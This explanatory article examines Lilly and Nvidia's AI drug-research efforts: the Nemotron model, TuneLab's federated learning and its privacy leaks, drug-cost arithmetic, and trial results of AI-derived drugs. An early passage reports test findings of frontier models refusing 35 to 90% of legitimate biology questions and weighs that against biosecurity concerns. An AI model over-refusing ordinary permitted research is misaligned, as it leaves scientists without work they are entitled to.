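Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, according to the model card from NVIDIA (2026). This makes it much faster than a model that uses all its parameters every time. It can process up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long trial reports. With its parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, one copy needs at least four of LillyPod's GPUs, so ten copies would occupy about 4% of the machine.

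Unlimited use matters most for agents, which can use millions of tokens in a night of reading papers and writing code. If 1,000 scientists each used 10 million tokens a day and an outside supplier charged $5 per million, Lilly would pay $50,000 a day, or about $12.5 million over 250 working days. Since that is only roughly 0.1% of Lilly's research budget, keeping control of the model and its data is probably a bigger attraction than saving money.

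Fuchs made his remark about private companies in connection with this work. Buntz reports it as an argument for Lilly controlling its own AI and mentions no refused request or dispute that might have prompted it. But suppliers' restrictions can hinder research. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90% of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than a newer model SecureBio was evaluating.

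Drug researchers ask about such subjects every day. SecureBio's questions may be more sensitive than typical ones, but a model that refused even a tenth of a scientist's questions would be frustrating to use. An agent could be even more frustrating, because one refusal might stop a long task partway through.

The suppliers have a serious argument. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model with its biological safety filters switched off. The model beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests, and it could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design. The same skills could help Lilly develop an antibody or help someone else make a weapon, and the supplier often cannot tell from a question which purpose the user has.

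Lilly is a known company with security staff and regulatory oversight, so the risk from its own scientists is small. The filters exist mainly because of other users. If no private company could restrict biological research, suppliers would have to serve anonymous customers on the same terms as Lilly. Open-weight models already weaken the protection filters provide, because people who download one can train it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot take it back.

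One compromise is to vet customers instead of blocking their questions. In September, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide to "eligible organizations" through a trusted-access programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). Lilly would presumably qualify, which might solve most of its practical problems. But OpenAI would still decide who was eligible, and Fuchs objects to that in principle.

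Lilly does work with these suppliers. According to R&D World, Lilly began collaborating with OpenAI on antimicrobials in 2024, the year Fuchs arrived. Nemotron also comes from a commercial supplier, Nvidia, which will decide whether to release a better version. If Nvidia stopped releasing new versions, Lilly could switch to another developer's open-weight model.

### AI in the factories

Rau thinks the excitement about AI is most justified in manufacturing, where he says Lilly uses it "all over the place". For example, cameras can take 70 or 80 pictures in a split second of an auto-injector, the device patients use for drugs such as Zepbound. A model then checks the pictures for defects. This is much easier than drug discovery because Lilly makes huge numbers of nearly identical injectors and an inspector can quickly find out whether the model was right.

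Lilly also uses AI to forecast demand. Rau told Fierce Biotech that this has greatly improved the balance between supply and demand, but he gave no figures. Good forecasts are valuable to Lilly because its weight-loss drugs were in short supply for long periods and a new factory takes years to build. But Lilly has also spent billions of dollars on factories, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better forecasts.

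Robots in Lilly's factories already inspect products and move medicines and injector parts. It is unclear whether Lilly had built digital twins of its production lines by October 2025, when NVIDIA wrote that Lilly "can create" them with NVIDIA's software and use them to test changes to entire supply chains.

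## TuneLab and the sharing of Lilly's models

Lilly's archive of experiments is also the basis of TuneLab, a platform that lets small biotech companies use some of Lilly's drug discovery models. In return, the companies help improve the models with their own measurements. Lilly launched the platform on 9 September 2025 and estimated that the data behind its first models had cost more than $1 billion to obtain, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access to AI-enabled drug* (2025). The data cover hundreds of thousands of molecules.

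The $1 billion is an estimate of past research spending, not the data's market price or the cost of building TuneLab, although NVIDIA blurs the difference by calling it "$1 billion worth" of data. If the archive covers 500,000 molecules, the average cost is about $2,000 per molecule. Few startups could afford to repeat even a tenth of that work.

### What a biotech company can use

TuneLab has two main models. ChemLab takes the structure of a small molecule, in SMILES notation, and predicts its ADMET properties. AbLab takes the amino acid sequences of an antibody and predicts its "developability", roughly whether it could be manufactured, stored and injected. As Trivedi explains in *Lilly TuneLab pharma-powered AI models now in Benchling*, a team can run either model first and test only the most promising candidates in the laboratory.

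The software company Revvity Signals, which helps to fund and run the programme, gives examples of the predictions in *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026). They stand in for routine tests like these:

| Property | What the laboratory measures | What a bad result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility | Whether a compound dissolves at a given acidity | The gut absorbs too little of a pill |
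| Permeability | How easily it crosses a layer of dog kidney cells | It may not get through the gut wall |
| Microsomal stability | How fast liver extracts break it down | Patients may need very frequent doses |
| CYP inhibition | Whether it blocks liver enzymes that process other drugs | Dangerous drug interactions |
| hERG binding | Whether it attaches to a channel that helps control the heartbeat | An irregular heart rhythm |
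| Antibody thermal stability | The temperature at which the antibody unfolds | A short shelf life |
| Antibody viscosity | How thick a concentrated solution is | An injection that is slow or painful |

Good predictions can save a company from making a molecule that would have failed for one of these reasons.

Counts of the models vary. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* gives 18 at launch, while CDD Vault, another software supplier, says ChemLab alone covers 33 ADMET measurements. The figures may differ mostly because sources count different things, since one model can make many predictions. In Revvity Signals' *Addendum #1* (2026), for instance, solubility at one pH is listed twice, once for each concentration.

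Chemists can access the models through software they already use. In January 2026, Schrödinger announced that it would add TuneLab to LiveDesign, its program for designing and comparing molecules. Schrödinger's *Advance Preclinical Drug Discovery with Lilly TuneLab in LiveDesign* now lists the connection as available. A chemist can see Lilly's prediction of a molecule's solubility beside Schrödinger's physics-based estimate of how well it binds. Benchling, CDD Vault and Revvity Signals offer similar access. Many biotech companies already store their measurements in these programs, which makes it easier to retrain the models on that data.

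Benchling (2026) said its agreement extended TuneLab's reach to more than 1,300 biotech customers, but far fewer companies have joined. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, named Circle Pharma and insitro as initial partners. Lilly did not say in its launch release how many companies had joined. By mid-2026 about 100 had, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report.

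Ricks told the Financial Times that the arrangement was "like the App Store" for scientists, and The Irish Times used the comparison in its headline, *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on 'App Store' for scientists* (2026). The comparison is loose because Apple's store sells software from thousands of developers to anyone with a phone, whereas TuneLab mostly offers Lilly's own models, and Lilly approves each company that applies through Revvity Signals.

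TuneLab was supposed to offer Nvidia's models as well as Lilly's. In October 2025, Nvidia wrote that TuneLab was "now the first drug discovery platform to offer" both Lilly's models and Nvidia's Clara models for biology. In February 2026, it wrote only of "plans to offer" such models, now under the BioNeMo name, so the October statement was probably premature. Revvity Signals included no Nvidia models in its July 2026 description of TuneLab, and Trivedi mentions only AbLab and ChemLab. A delay would matter little to most companies, since they can already download many of Nvidia's models for free.

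Lilly also promised models that predict what a small molecule does in a living animal. These could be much more valuable, because animal data are expensive and a startup may have results for only a few compounds. According to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised insitro, Lilly is developing such models with insitro, a company that applies machine learning to drug discovery. Lilly said its animal models would be available only on TuneLab, but Goodwin says insitro can also offer the jointly developed ones to its own partners. The example models on Revvity Signals' 2026 list still predict the results of tests done outside the body.

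### How federated learning works

A startup's unpublished molecules may be its most valuable property, so it would hardly send them to a larger competitor. TuneLab uses federated learning, in which the model travels to the data. In Revvity Signals' version, one cycle goes like this:

1. Each company receives the current model in its own private section of Revvity's cloud.
2. Its chemists use the predictions to choose molecules, then make and test them.
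3. The software retrains the company's copy of the model on the results.
4. The software encrypts the retrained model and sends it to a "federation partner", an outside AI company that Lilly has selected. The molecules and measurements stay behind.
5. The federation partner combines the models from all the companies, checks the result and sends it back to everyone.

At launch, Rhino Federated Computing supplied the platform for this, using Nvidia's free FLARE software, Buntz reported.

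Lilly does not appear to have published the rule for combining the models. The standard method is federated averaging:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w stands for the new model's parameters, w₁ for the first company's parameters after training, and n₁ for the number of measurements that company has. K is the number of companies and n is the total number of measurements. A company with a tenth of the measurements therefore has a tenth of the influence on the new model.

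Suppose company A has 3,000 measurements and company B has 1,000, and one parameter of the shared model starts at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.58 at A and to 0.42 at B. The new value is 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.54. The same calculation applies to every other parameter, and there may be millions.

If each company takes only one training step on all its data, this average is exactly what they would have got by pooling their data and taking one step together. This is because the error on the pooled data is a weighted average of the errors at A and B, so the direction that reduces it is the same weighted average of the two companies' directions. In practice, companies take many steps between averages because sending the model back and forth is slow. Their copies diverge, so the average only approximates the result of training on pooled data.

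Weighting by data can also leave a small company with little influence. If B had 1,000 of 100,000 measurements, its share would be 1%, and the shared model might hardly improve for the unusual chemistry B cares about. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns that the method can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. Drug Discovery News reported Lilly's estimate that more than 90% of participants would benefit from its models, so a few might not.

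NVIDIA has published a small demonstration of federated averaging with a protein model:

| Site | Samples | Accuracy, trained alone | Accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,844 | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 2,921 | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 2,151 | 79.2% | 82.1% |

All three sites did better together, with gains ranging from 2.4 percentage points at the site with the most data to 3.6 at the site with the least. Smaller gains for sites with more data are expected, but three sites are too few to establish a pattern, and Nvidia probably created them by dividing up a single dataset. Real drugmakers' data differ much more, partly because each laboratory runs its tests differently. Lilly asks participants for their experimental protocols, which should help it judge which measurements are comparable.

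### What the updates can reveal

The federation partner returns only updated models, but these carry information about the training data because training on the data changes their parameters. Revvity Signals therefore goes too far when it says this arrangement makes it "impossible" for other organisations, including Lilly, to know about the data.

For example, suppose a very simple model predicts solubility by starting from a baseline and adding a fixed amount for each ring and each sulphur atom in the molecule. A company trains it for one step on a single molecule. The baseline rises by 0.2, the amount per ring rises by 0.6 and the amount per sulphur atom stays the same. In this kind of model, each amount changes by the baseline's change multiplied by the number of times the feature occurs, so the molecule must have three rings and no sulphur. Someone who knew the step size was 0.1 could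 also work out that the measured solubility was 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 units above the model's prediction.

A real update mixes the effects of hundreds or thousands of measurements in a neural network, which makes it far harder to read. But researchers showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct individual training images from the updates of some neural networks. A competitor who suspected that a startup was working on a certain compound may also be able to check, because models often predict molecules from their training data unusually well.

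Averaging hides each company's contribution only if enough companies take part. In the example with two companies, A knows its own value (0.58), the new average (0.54) and perhaps the weights. If it does know the weights, it can solve for B's value: (0.54 − 0.75 × 0.58) ÷ 0.25 = 0.42. With 100 companies, A could recover only a weighted average of the other 99 values.

TuneLab has three main technical safeguards. Each company's molecules and measurements stay in its own part of the cloud, the software encrypts models on the way to the federation partner, and this partner is separate from Lilly. Each company also signs an agreement with Lilly. These measures protect well against an outsider who intercepts the traffic, but less well against the federation partner itself, which would normally have to decrypt each company's model before averaging it.

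Two further techniques can reduce that risk. In secure aggregation, companies disguise their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, A might add 7 to its update and B subtract 7 from its own, so the partner gets the right sum without seeing either real value. In differential privacy, companies add random noise that does not cancel out, which limits what anyone can learn about a single measurement but makes the model somewhat less accurate. FLARE supports encrypted averaging and adding noise. Revvity Signals lists none of these techniques among TuneLab's safeguards, although the federation partners may use them.

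Companies that sell federated learning know about the problem. *Federated data collaboration in BioPharma leveraging NVIDIA FLARE and BioNeMo*, a 2024 presentation by Dobson and Roehm of Apheris, says that "federation alone cannot solve the issue of trust". Apheris sells software for such projects, so the presenters had a commercial reason to raise the problem and offer a solution. For most startups, the remaining risk is probably much smaller than that of sending Lilly their molecular structures directly, but it may still be too high for a company whose whole value lies in one unpatented family of molecules.

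### How much shared data improves a model

Lilly does not appear to have published any measured gain in accuracy from its partners' data. The best evidence on whether to expect one comes from earlier projects among large drugmakers.

The best known is MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drugmakers, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. They shared only the model's earlier layers, which turn a chemical structure into features. Each company kept its final layers, which turn those features into predictions for its own tests, so it did not have to reveal what it was testing or make its tests match anyone else's. MELLODDY also used secure aggregation.

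The partners reported that the shared model was about 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive than models trained on one company's data. It could also make confident predictions for about 10% more of the range of molecules. These gains are modest for three years' work with so much data, but each partner already had a huge archive of its own. The improvement was markedly larger for tests of safety and of how drugs move through the body, which ChemLab covers.

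A more recent project had a larger effect. Five companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, jointly retrained OpenFold3 in less than ten weeks on 20,167 private structures of small molecules bound to proteins, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Apheris reports that the share of small molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 structures that were not in its training data.

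Apheris compares the result with the public model the companies started from. Each company could presumably have achieved part of the gain by retraining that model on its own structures, without sharing anything. MELLODDY's comparison with single-company models is a stricter test, which may partly explain its smaller gains.

TuneLab would need the same comparison. Lilly could take molecules from a partner's newest chemistry and predict their properties with three models: Lilly's original, a copy retrained only on that partner's data, and the federated version. If the retrained copy did as well as the federated version, the partner would be getting little from the other companies' contributions, though it would still benefit from Lilly's.

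The amount of new data is also fairly small. Revvity Signals asks each company working on small molecules for at least 1,000 measurements a year, such as five tests on each of 200 molecules. Antibody companies must provide at least one type of measurement for 125 sequences. If 100 companies each gave 1,000 measurements, TuneLab would gain 100,000 a year. Lilly already has data on hundreds of thousands of molecules, probably with several measurements for many of them. The partners' data will be most useful where their molecules differ from Lilly's. Circle Pharma, for example, works on macrocycles, large ring-shaped molecules on which ordinary small-molecule models often do poorly.

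### What each side gets

Startups seem to get a good deal. They would run many of the required tests anyway, and Revvity Signals accepts old results as well as new ones. At the rough average of $2,000 per molecule, a startup that contributes data on 200 molecules would be sharing $400,000 of research in exchange for models built on about $1 billion of research. Lilly also claims no rights to what the startups discover, according to Drug Discovery News.

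Access is only partly free. Participants in Revvity's programme must already be paying for some of its software. They get up to five free one-year licences for each of several other products, and a starter pack of "modeling tokens", which they spend to run models. They may later have to buy more, which gives software suppliers their own reason to promote TuneLab.

Lilly benefits most directly from better models, which its own scientists also use. Daniel Skovronsky, Lilly's chief scientific officer, called TuneLab "an equalizer" for smaller companies. It may well be one, but Lilly gives up little by offering it. A startup with good solubility predictions is no great threat to a company that can pay for phase 3 trials and factories, and the startup may become a useful supplier of drug candidates.

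Lilly can also get to know such companies early. It learns who has applied, what kind of molecules they work on and how they test them, even if it never sees the molecules' structures. TuneLab belongs to Catalyze360, the part of Lilly that invests in startups, rents them laboratory space and helps them develop drugs. A company could join for the predictions and later accept investment from Lilly, move into its laboratories and license it a drug. Lilly spends billions of dollars on acquiring experimental drugs, so knowing even slightly more about which drugs are coming could be worth more than the partners' data.

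A company can also partner with Lilly before it joins TuneLab. The podcast episode *How Eli Lilly's new platform TuneLab codevelops AI models with biotech* (2025) lists Superluminal among the early users. A month before TuneLab's launch, Lilly had agreed to a drug discovery deal with Superluminal worth up to $1.3 billion. An existing partner has less reason to worry about what Lilly might learn, so early enrolment by such companies is weak evidence of how much companies without ties to Lilly trust the system.

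Drug Discovery News warns that TuneLab could become a standard for judging early drug candidates and tie startups more closely to Lilly. If many companies use the same model's scores to discard molecules, they will share its mistakes. They might all discard a good molecule without testing it because it resembles some of Lilly's old failures. A startup can limit this risk by occasionally making a few molecules that the model rejects.

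Leaving TuneLab may be harder than joining it. A startup can stop sending updates, but the federation partner cannot simply remove the startup's past contributions from a model that others have since retrained. If one of Lilly's competitors later buys the startup, the buyer may want to know exactly what the startup shared.

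## Whether AI makes drug development faster or more successful

Nvidia and Lilly hope their laboratory will get better medicines to patients sooner. Nobody can test this yet from the laboratory's own results, so the evidence has to come from data on how long each stage of development takes, where candidates fail, and how drugs that other companies found or designed with AI have performed in people. The FDA had approved none of those drugs as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

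### What the executives expect

Salian reports that when Huang and Ricks shared a stage in January, Ricks talked about turning drug discovery into engineering and Huang said, "Hopefully we can bend the arc of history." In that account, neither man says how many years AI might save or how many more drugs might succeed.

Rau told Fierce Biotech that he hopes to cut the time it takes to develop a new drug from the typical ten years to five. He expects to save that time by automating clinical trial tasks, such as enrolling patients, and by improving manufacturing. He called the idea that companies will now discover medicines in three months "particularly damaging and destructive".

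Fuchs told Buntz, "You cannot accelerate a cancer trial or a neuro trial," because "the bottleneck is biology". To find out whether a drug helps people with cancer live longer, doctors have to wait and see how long the patients live. Fuchs seems to contradict Rau, but the two men may have different parts of a trial in mind, since a company can recruit patients faster but the time a drug needs to show its effect is mostly fixed.

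Ricks is more cautious in interviews than he was on stage. In a November 2025 episode of *Cheeky Pint*, he estimated that people know 10 to 15% of human biology, after one of the hosts raised the chemist Derek Lowe's argument that AI helps little with choosing targets or predicting toxicity in people. Ricks did not dispute the argument, and replied that models need a far more complete record of biology to learn from before they get "a lot better".

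In March 2026 Ricks said language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because developers train them on human language (Fortune, 2026). Given GPT-6's later protein designs, his assessment looks too pessimistic for some tasks, but not for predicting whole biological systems.

### Where the time and money go

Estimates of what a new drug costs vary widely. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives $2.6 billion and up to 15 years. Ricks said a drug costs $3.5 to $4 billion, with more than 60% of that spent on the last step, and spends about ten years in the clinic, or a little less than seven at Lilly. Such totals include the cost of failed candidates, and some also include the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

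The success rates are just as uncertain. According to FDA figures quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass phase 3. The industry group BIO, which studied trials from 2011 to 2020, put the rates at 52%, 29% and 58%, and found that 91% of applications then won approval. The two sets of figures differ widely on phase 3, but both imply that only about 6 to 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients.

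To see what AI could change, it helps to have figures for every stage from a single source. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, who all worked at Lilly, published a set in 2010 in *How to improve R&D productivity*. Their costs are in 2008 dollars and are too low for today, but the method still works:

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing | Cost of one attempt | Chance of approval on entry | Cost per approved drug |
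|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 1.0 | 80% | $1m | 4.1% | $24m |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 75% | $2.5m | 5.1% | $49m |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% | $10m | 6.9% | $146m |
| Animal tests | 1.0 | 69% | $5m | 8.1% | $62m |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | $15m | 11.7% | $128m |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | $40m | 21.7% | $185m |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | $150m | 63.7% | $235m |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% | $40m | 91% | $44m |
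| Total | 13.5 | | | | $873m |

The first three stages, the joint laboratory's main focus, take four and a half years. If AI halved that, a company would save two and a quarter years. Adding one year of animal tests and Ricks's ten years in the clinic brings the whole process to 15.5 years, so the saving would be about 15%. For Lilly, with seven years in the clinic, it would be 18%. Two years is a long time for a patient, and saving them could be worth a great deal to a company whose patent is running out, but the change would be far smaller than some people expect.

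The last column of the table comes from this formula:

cost per approved drug = C₁/p₁ + C₂/p₂ + … + C₈/p₈

C is the cost of putting one candidate through a stage, and p is the chance that a candidate entering that stage is eventually approved. For phase 2, p is 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.217, so the cost per approved drug is $40 million ÷ 0.217 = $185 million. On average, a company pays for four to five phase 2 trials to get one approved drug.

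If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 34% to 50%, the company would need fewer candidates at each of the six stages through phase 2, so those stages would cost 32% less per approved drug. Their cost would fall from $594 million to $404 million, and the total from $873 million to $683 million, a saving of 22%. If AI instead halved the cost of the three discovery stages and left the success rates unchanged, the company would save only $109 million, or about 13%.

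The result changes if phase 3 costs as much as Ricks says. At $3.75 billion per drug, with 60% of it spent in phase 3, a better phase 2 success rate would not reduce the phase 3 spending, because the company would still need the same number of phase 3 trials for each approval. It would save 32% of the other $1.5 billion, which is $480 million, or 13% of the total. Raising the phase 3 success rate from 70% to 80% would save almost as much. Ricks said that a phase 3 programme costs Lilly more than $1 billion a year, so avoiding one phase 3 failure could save enough to pay for all five years of the joint laboratory.

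By these figures, picking drugs that work is worth more than designing them quickly, and picking them well depends heavily on choosing the right target. In October 2026 AstraZeneca agreed a deal with insitro to find targets for liver and heart disease, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*. AstraZeneca will pay $40 million upfront and up to $1.46 billion more if the work succeeds, so less than 3% of the possible total is guaranteed.

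### AI-derived drugs in human trials

The label "AI-discovered" covers very different kinds of work. AI suggested the target for some of the drugs below, but for others it only helped improve a molecule for an already known target.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or simulation did | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped choose the molecule | Known | Succeeded in phase 3; under FDA review |
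| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Suggested the target and designed the molecule | New for the disease | Promising small trial; now in phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Known | In phase 3 |
| IAM1363 | HER2-positive cancers | Helped design the molecule | Known | In phase 1 |
| REC-994 | Blood vessel malformations in the brain | Picked an existing compound | None chosen in advance | Dropped after phase 2 |
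| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Linked the target to the disease | New for the disease | Failed in phase 2a |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Suggested the target | New for the disease | Dropped after an early trial |

**Zasocitinib** has come furthest. It is a pill that blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. In two phase 3 psoriasis trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which draws on Takeda's announcements. In another Takeda trial, zasocitinib did better than Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's drug for the same target, by a statistically significant margin, according to Chu's *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis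 blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether this counts as a success for AI is debatable. The biotech company Nimbus found the molecule by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug" because Nimbus had identified the molecule in 2020. The target was not new either, since Bristol Myers Squibb was already running large trials that year of Sotyktu, which acts on the same target.

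The trial against Sotyktu is still good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target. But it compared only one pair of drugs, and Nimbus's chemists had the advantage of being able to study a competitor's compound that already worked.

**Rentosertib** is a better test of AI because Insilico Medicine used AI for both main steps. The company used its software to identify a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for animal tests. Paul and colleagues' figure for those stages is four and a half years.

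In June 2025, Xu and colleagues published the results of a phase 2a trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and measured how much air each patient could blow out after a full breath. Patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3.

This is encouraging, because the disease normally makes that number fall. But each group had only 17 or 18 people. The published uncertainty ranges are 10.9 to 185.9 for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. These give a rough difference between the two groups of 119 millilitres, with a range of about −11 to 248, so chance could explain it. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

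Insilico gave rentosertib to the first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 people, and the main results are due in October 2029, according to the trial registry. Insilico began phase 1 in early 2022, so the drug will have spent more than seven and a half years in clinical trials before a regulator can consider those results. AI may have saved three years at the start of development, but the trials are taking about as long as they would for any other drug.

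Recursion's **REC-994** came from a different method, in which researchers do not choose a target. Researchers switched off a gene in human cells to imitate cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. They then treated the cells with each of about 2,100 known compounds, photographed them, and used software to find the compounds that made diseased cells look healthy.

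Recursion tested two doses of the drug against placebo in 62 patients for a year. It appeared safe, and the malformations appeared to shrink on brain scans in some patients on the higher dose. The company dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed the improvement. Images of cells in a dish had been a poor guide to the disease. Closed loops have the same problem when they optimise the wrong measurement.

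BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema, did no better than placebo at reducing itching and inflammation in 2023. Verge Genomics used data from human tissue to find a target for ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Bilodeau reports that the company's drug, VRG50635, did not get beyond an early trial. Many ALS drugs chosen without AI have also failed, so this failure is little evidence about Verge's method.

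The sample is small, but the only AI-developed drug that has clearly succeeded in a large trial acts on a target that other researchers had already shown to matter. The drugs for which AI suggested something new have either failed or not yet had a large trial. GB-0895 and IAM1363 are therefore more likely than average to work, because both act on proteins that existing drugs target. If they do work, the credit will belong partly to the people who established those targets. Rentosertib's phase 3 results will be more informative about AI's contribution than the results for either of those drugs.

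Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has no results in people yet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced "positive preclinical results" and said it was moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". On the same day it raised $5 billion, five times the maximum that Nvidia and Lilly will spend on their laboratory. Jensen (2026) notes in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the company has received the two largest investments in biotech this year. Investors evidently believe in its models, though they have not seen trial data.

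Lilly seems to be at a similar stage with its own AI-designed molecules. In the *Cheeky Pint* interview, Ricks discussed small molecules for difficult targets like the GLP-1 receptor and said he did not know of one from "the machine-driven discovery process" that had reached the clinic, though he added that "they're coming."

### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

Individual drugs cannot settle this question, so researchers have counted how many AI-discovered drugs succeed in trials. Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, in 2024. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 had succeeded (88%), as had four of the ten that had completed phase 2. Bilodeau similarly wrote in 2026 that AI-derived drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but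 that the advantage may not last.

With 24 drugs, the true phase 1 success rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97%. That whole range is above BIO's industry average of 52%, but it includes the FDA's figure of 70%, so whether AI-derived drugs have done better depends on the choice of average. The phase 2 range is 12 to 74%, so AI could be making drugs much worse or much better.

The comparison is also unfair in several ways. Companies that use AI often work on known targets, where surprises are less likely, and some of their drugs are old compounds with known safety profiles. A young company with two candidates has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre trial, whereas a large drugmaker with fifty might stop. Industry averages also count drugs that companies abandoned for commercial reasons as failures, even if nothing was wrong with the drug.

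A higher phase 1 success rate is still plausible, because ADMET models can screen out some of the molecules whose problems would otherwise first appear in phase 1. But a higher rate helps only if the additional drugs that pass are good ones. If AI raised the phase 1 rate in Paul and colleagues' table from 54% to 88%, and the additional drugs all failed in phase 2 because their targets were wrong, the phase 2 rate would fall to 21%. The company would pay for many more phase 2 trials and get the same number of approved drugs, so the cost per approved drug would rise by about $115 million, or 13%.

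A reliable answer will take years. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 40%, researchers would need results from roughly 140 AI-derived drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on which drugs count as AI-derived. Most drugmakers now use some AI in chemistry, so there may soon be few new drugs developed without it for comparison.

A fairer study would match each AI-derived drug with a conventional one that had the same target, or at least was meant for the same disease and begun in the same year. Lilly could use its own records to make a similar comparison between molecules its models proposed and those its chemists proposed for the same project, but it has not said that it plans to.

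### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up only design, work will pile up at the next stage. Some evidence suggests this is happening. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

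These are opinions rather than measurements, and the scientists came from many fields, not just drug research. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google also sells AI, although that gives it little reason to exaggerate a backlog.

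A longer list of untested molecules does no harm if a model can also rank them well. Suppose a laboratory can test 40 molecules a week, and its chemists, who used to propose 40 a week, now propose 60 with a model's help. After a year, 1,040 molecules are waiting, or half a year's work, and the laboratory has no more results than before. But if the model can also rank the molecules, so that four of the 40 tested each week work instead of two, the laboratory finds good ones twice as fast. The molecules left on the list would mostly be the worst ones.

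Ranking hypotheses well therefore matters more than generating a longer list of them, but the survey did not cover ranking quality. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that "we don't specifically look at the quality of these hypotheses", though he suspects that many are worth considering. He thinks AI could help choose among them by scoring each for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Closed loops already do a simple version of this when they pick the next batch of molecules.

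Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on verification. A biologist usually has to make a protein to check a prediction about it, while a mathematician can check a proof on a computer.

Gamble reports that about half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. This could be a problem for drug research, because diseases with no good treatment often require drugs that act on unfamiliar targets. A model trained on past successes will tend to make its most confident predictions about molecules and targets that resemble them.

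OpenAI's researchers surveyed a more hopeful group of scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were not a neutral sample, because all of them were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Those tasks take up much of a researcher's week but seldom delay a new drug.

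### Faster laboratories and fuller trials

People who are optimistic about AI reasonably reply that companies can speed up testing too, using robots in the laboratory. Ricks wants "robotic 24/7 experiments" that produce training data, and the joint laboratory should run some of these. According to pharmaphorum, Iambic's method is a closed loop of AI and automated chemistry and biology, so IAM1363 is an early example of a drug from such a system reaching patients.

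James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, is more doubtful. He told Hall that automated laboratories are "still fairly limited", doing "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Lilly can afford them, but spending more will not speed up a toxicity study in rats if the harm takes three months to appear.

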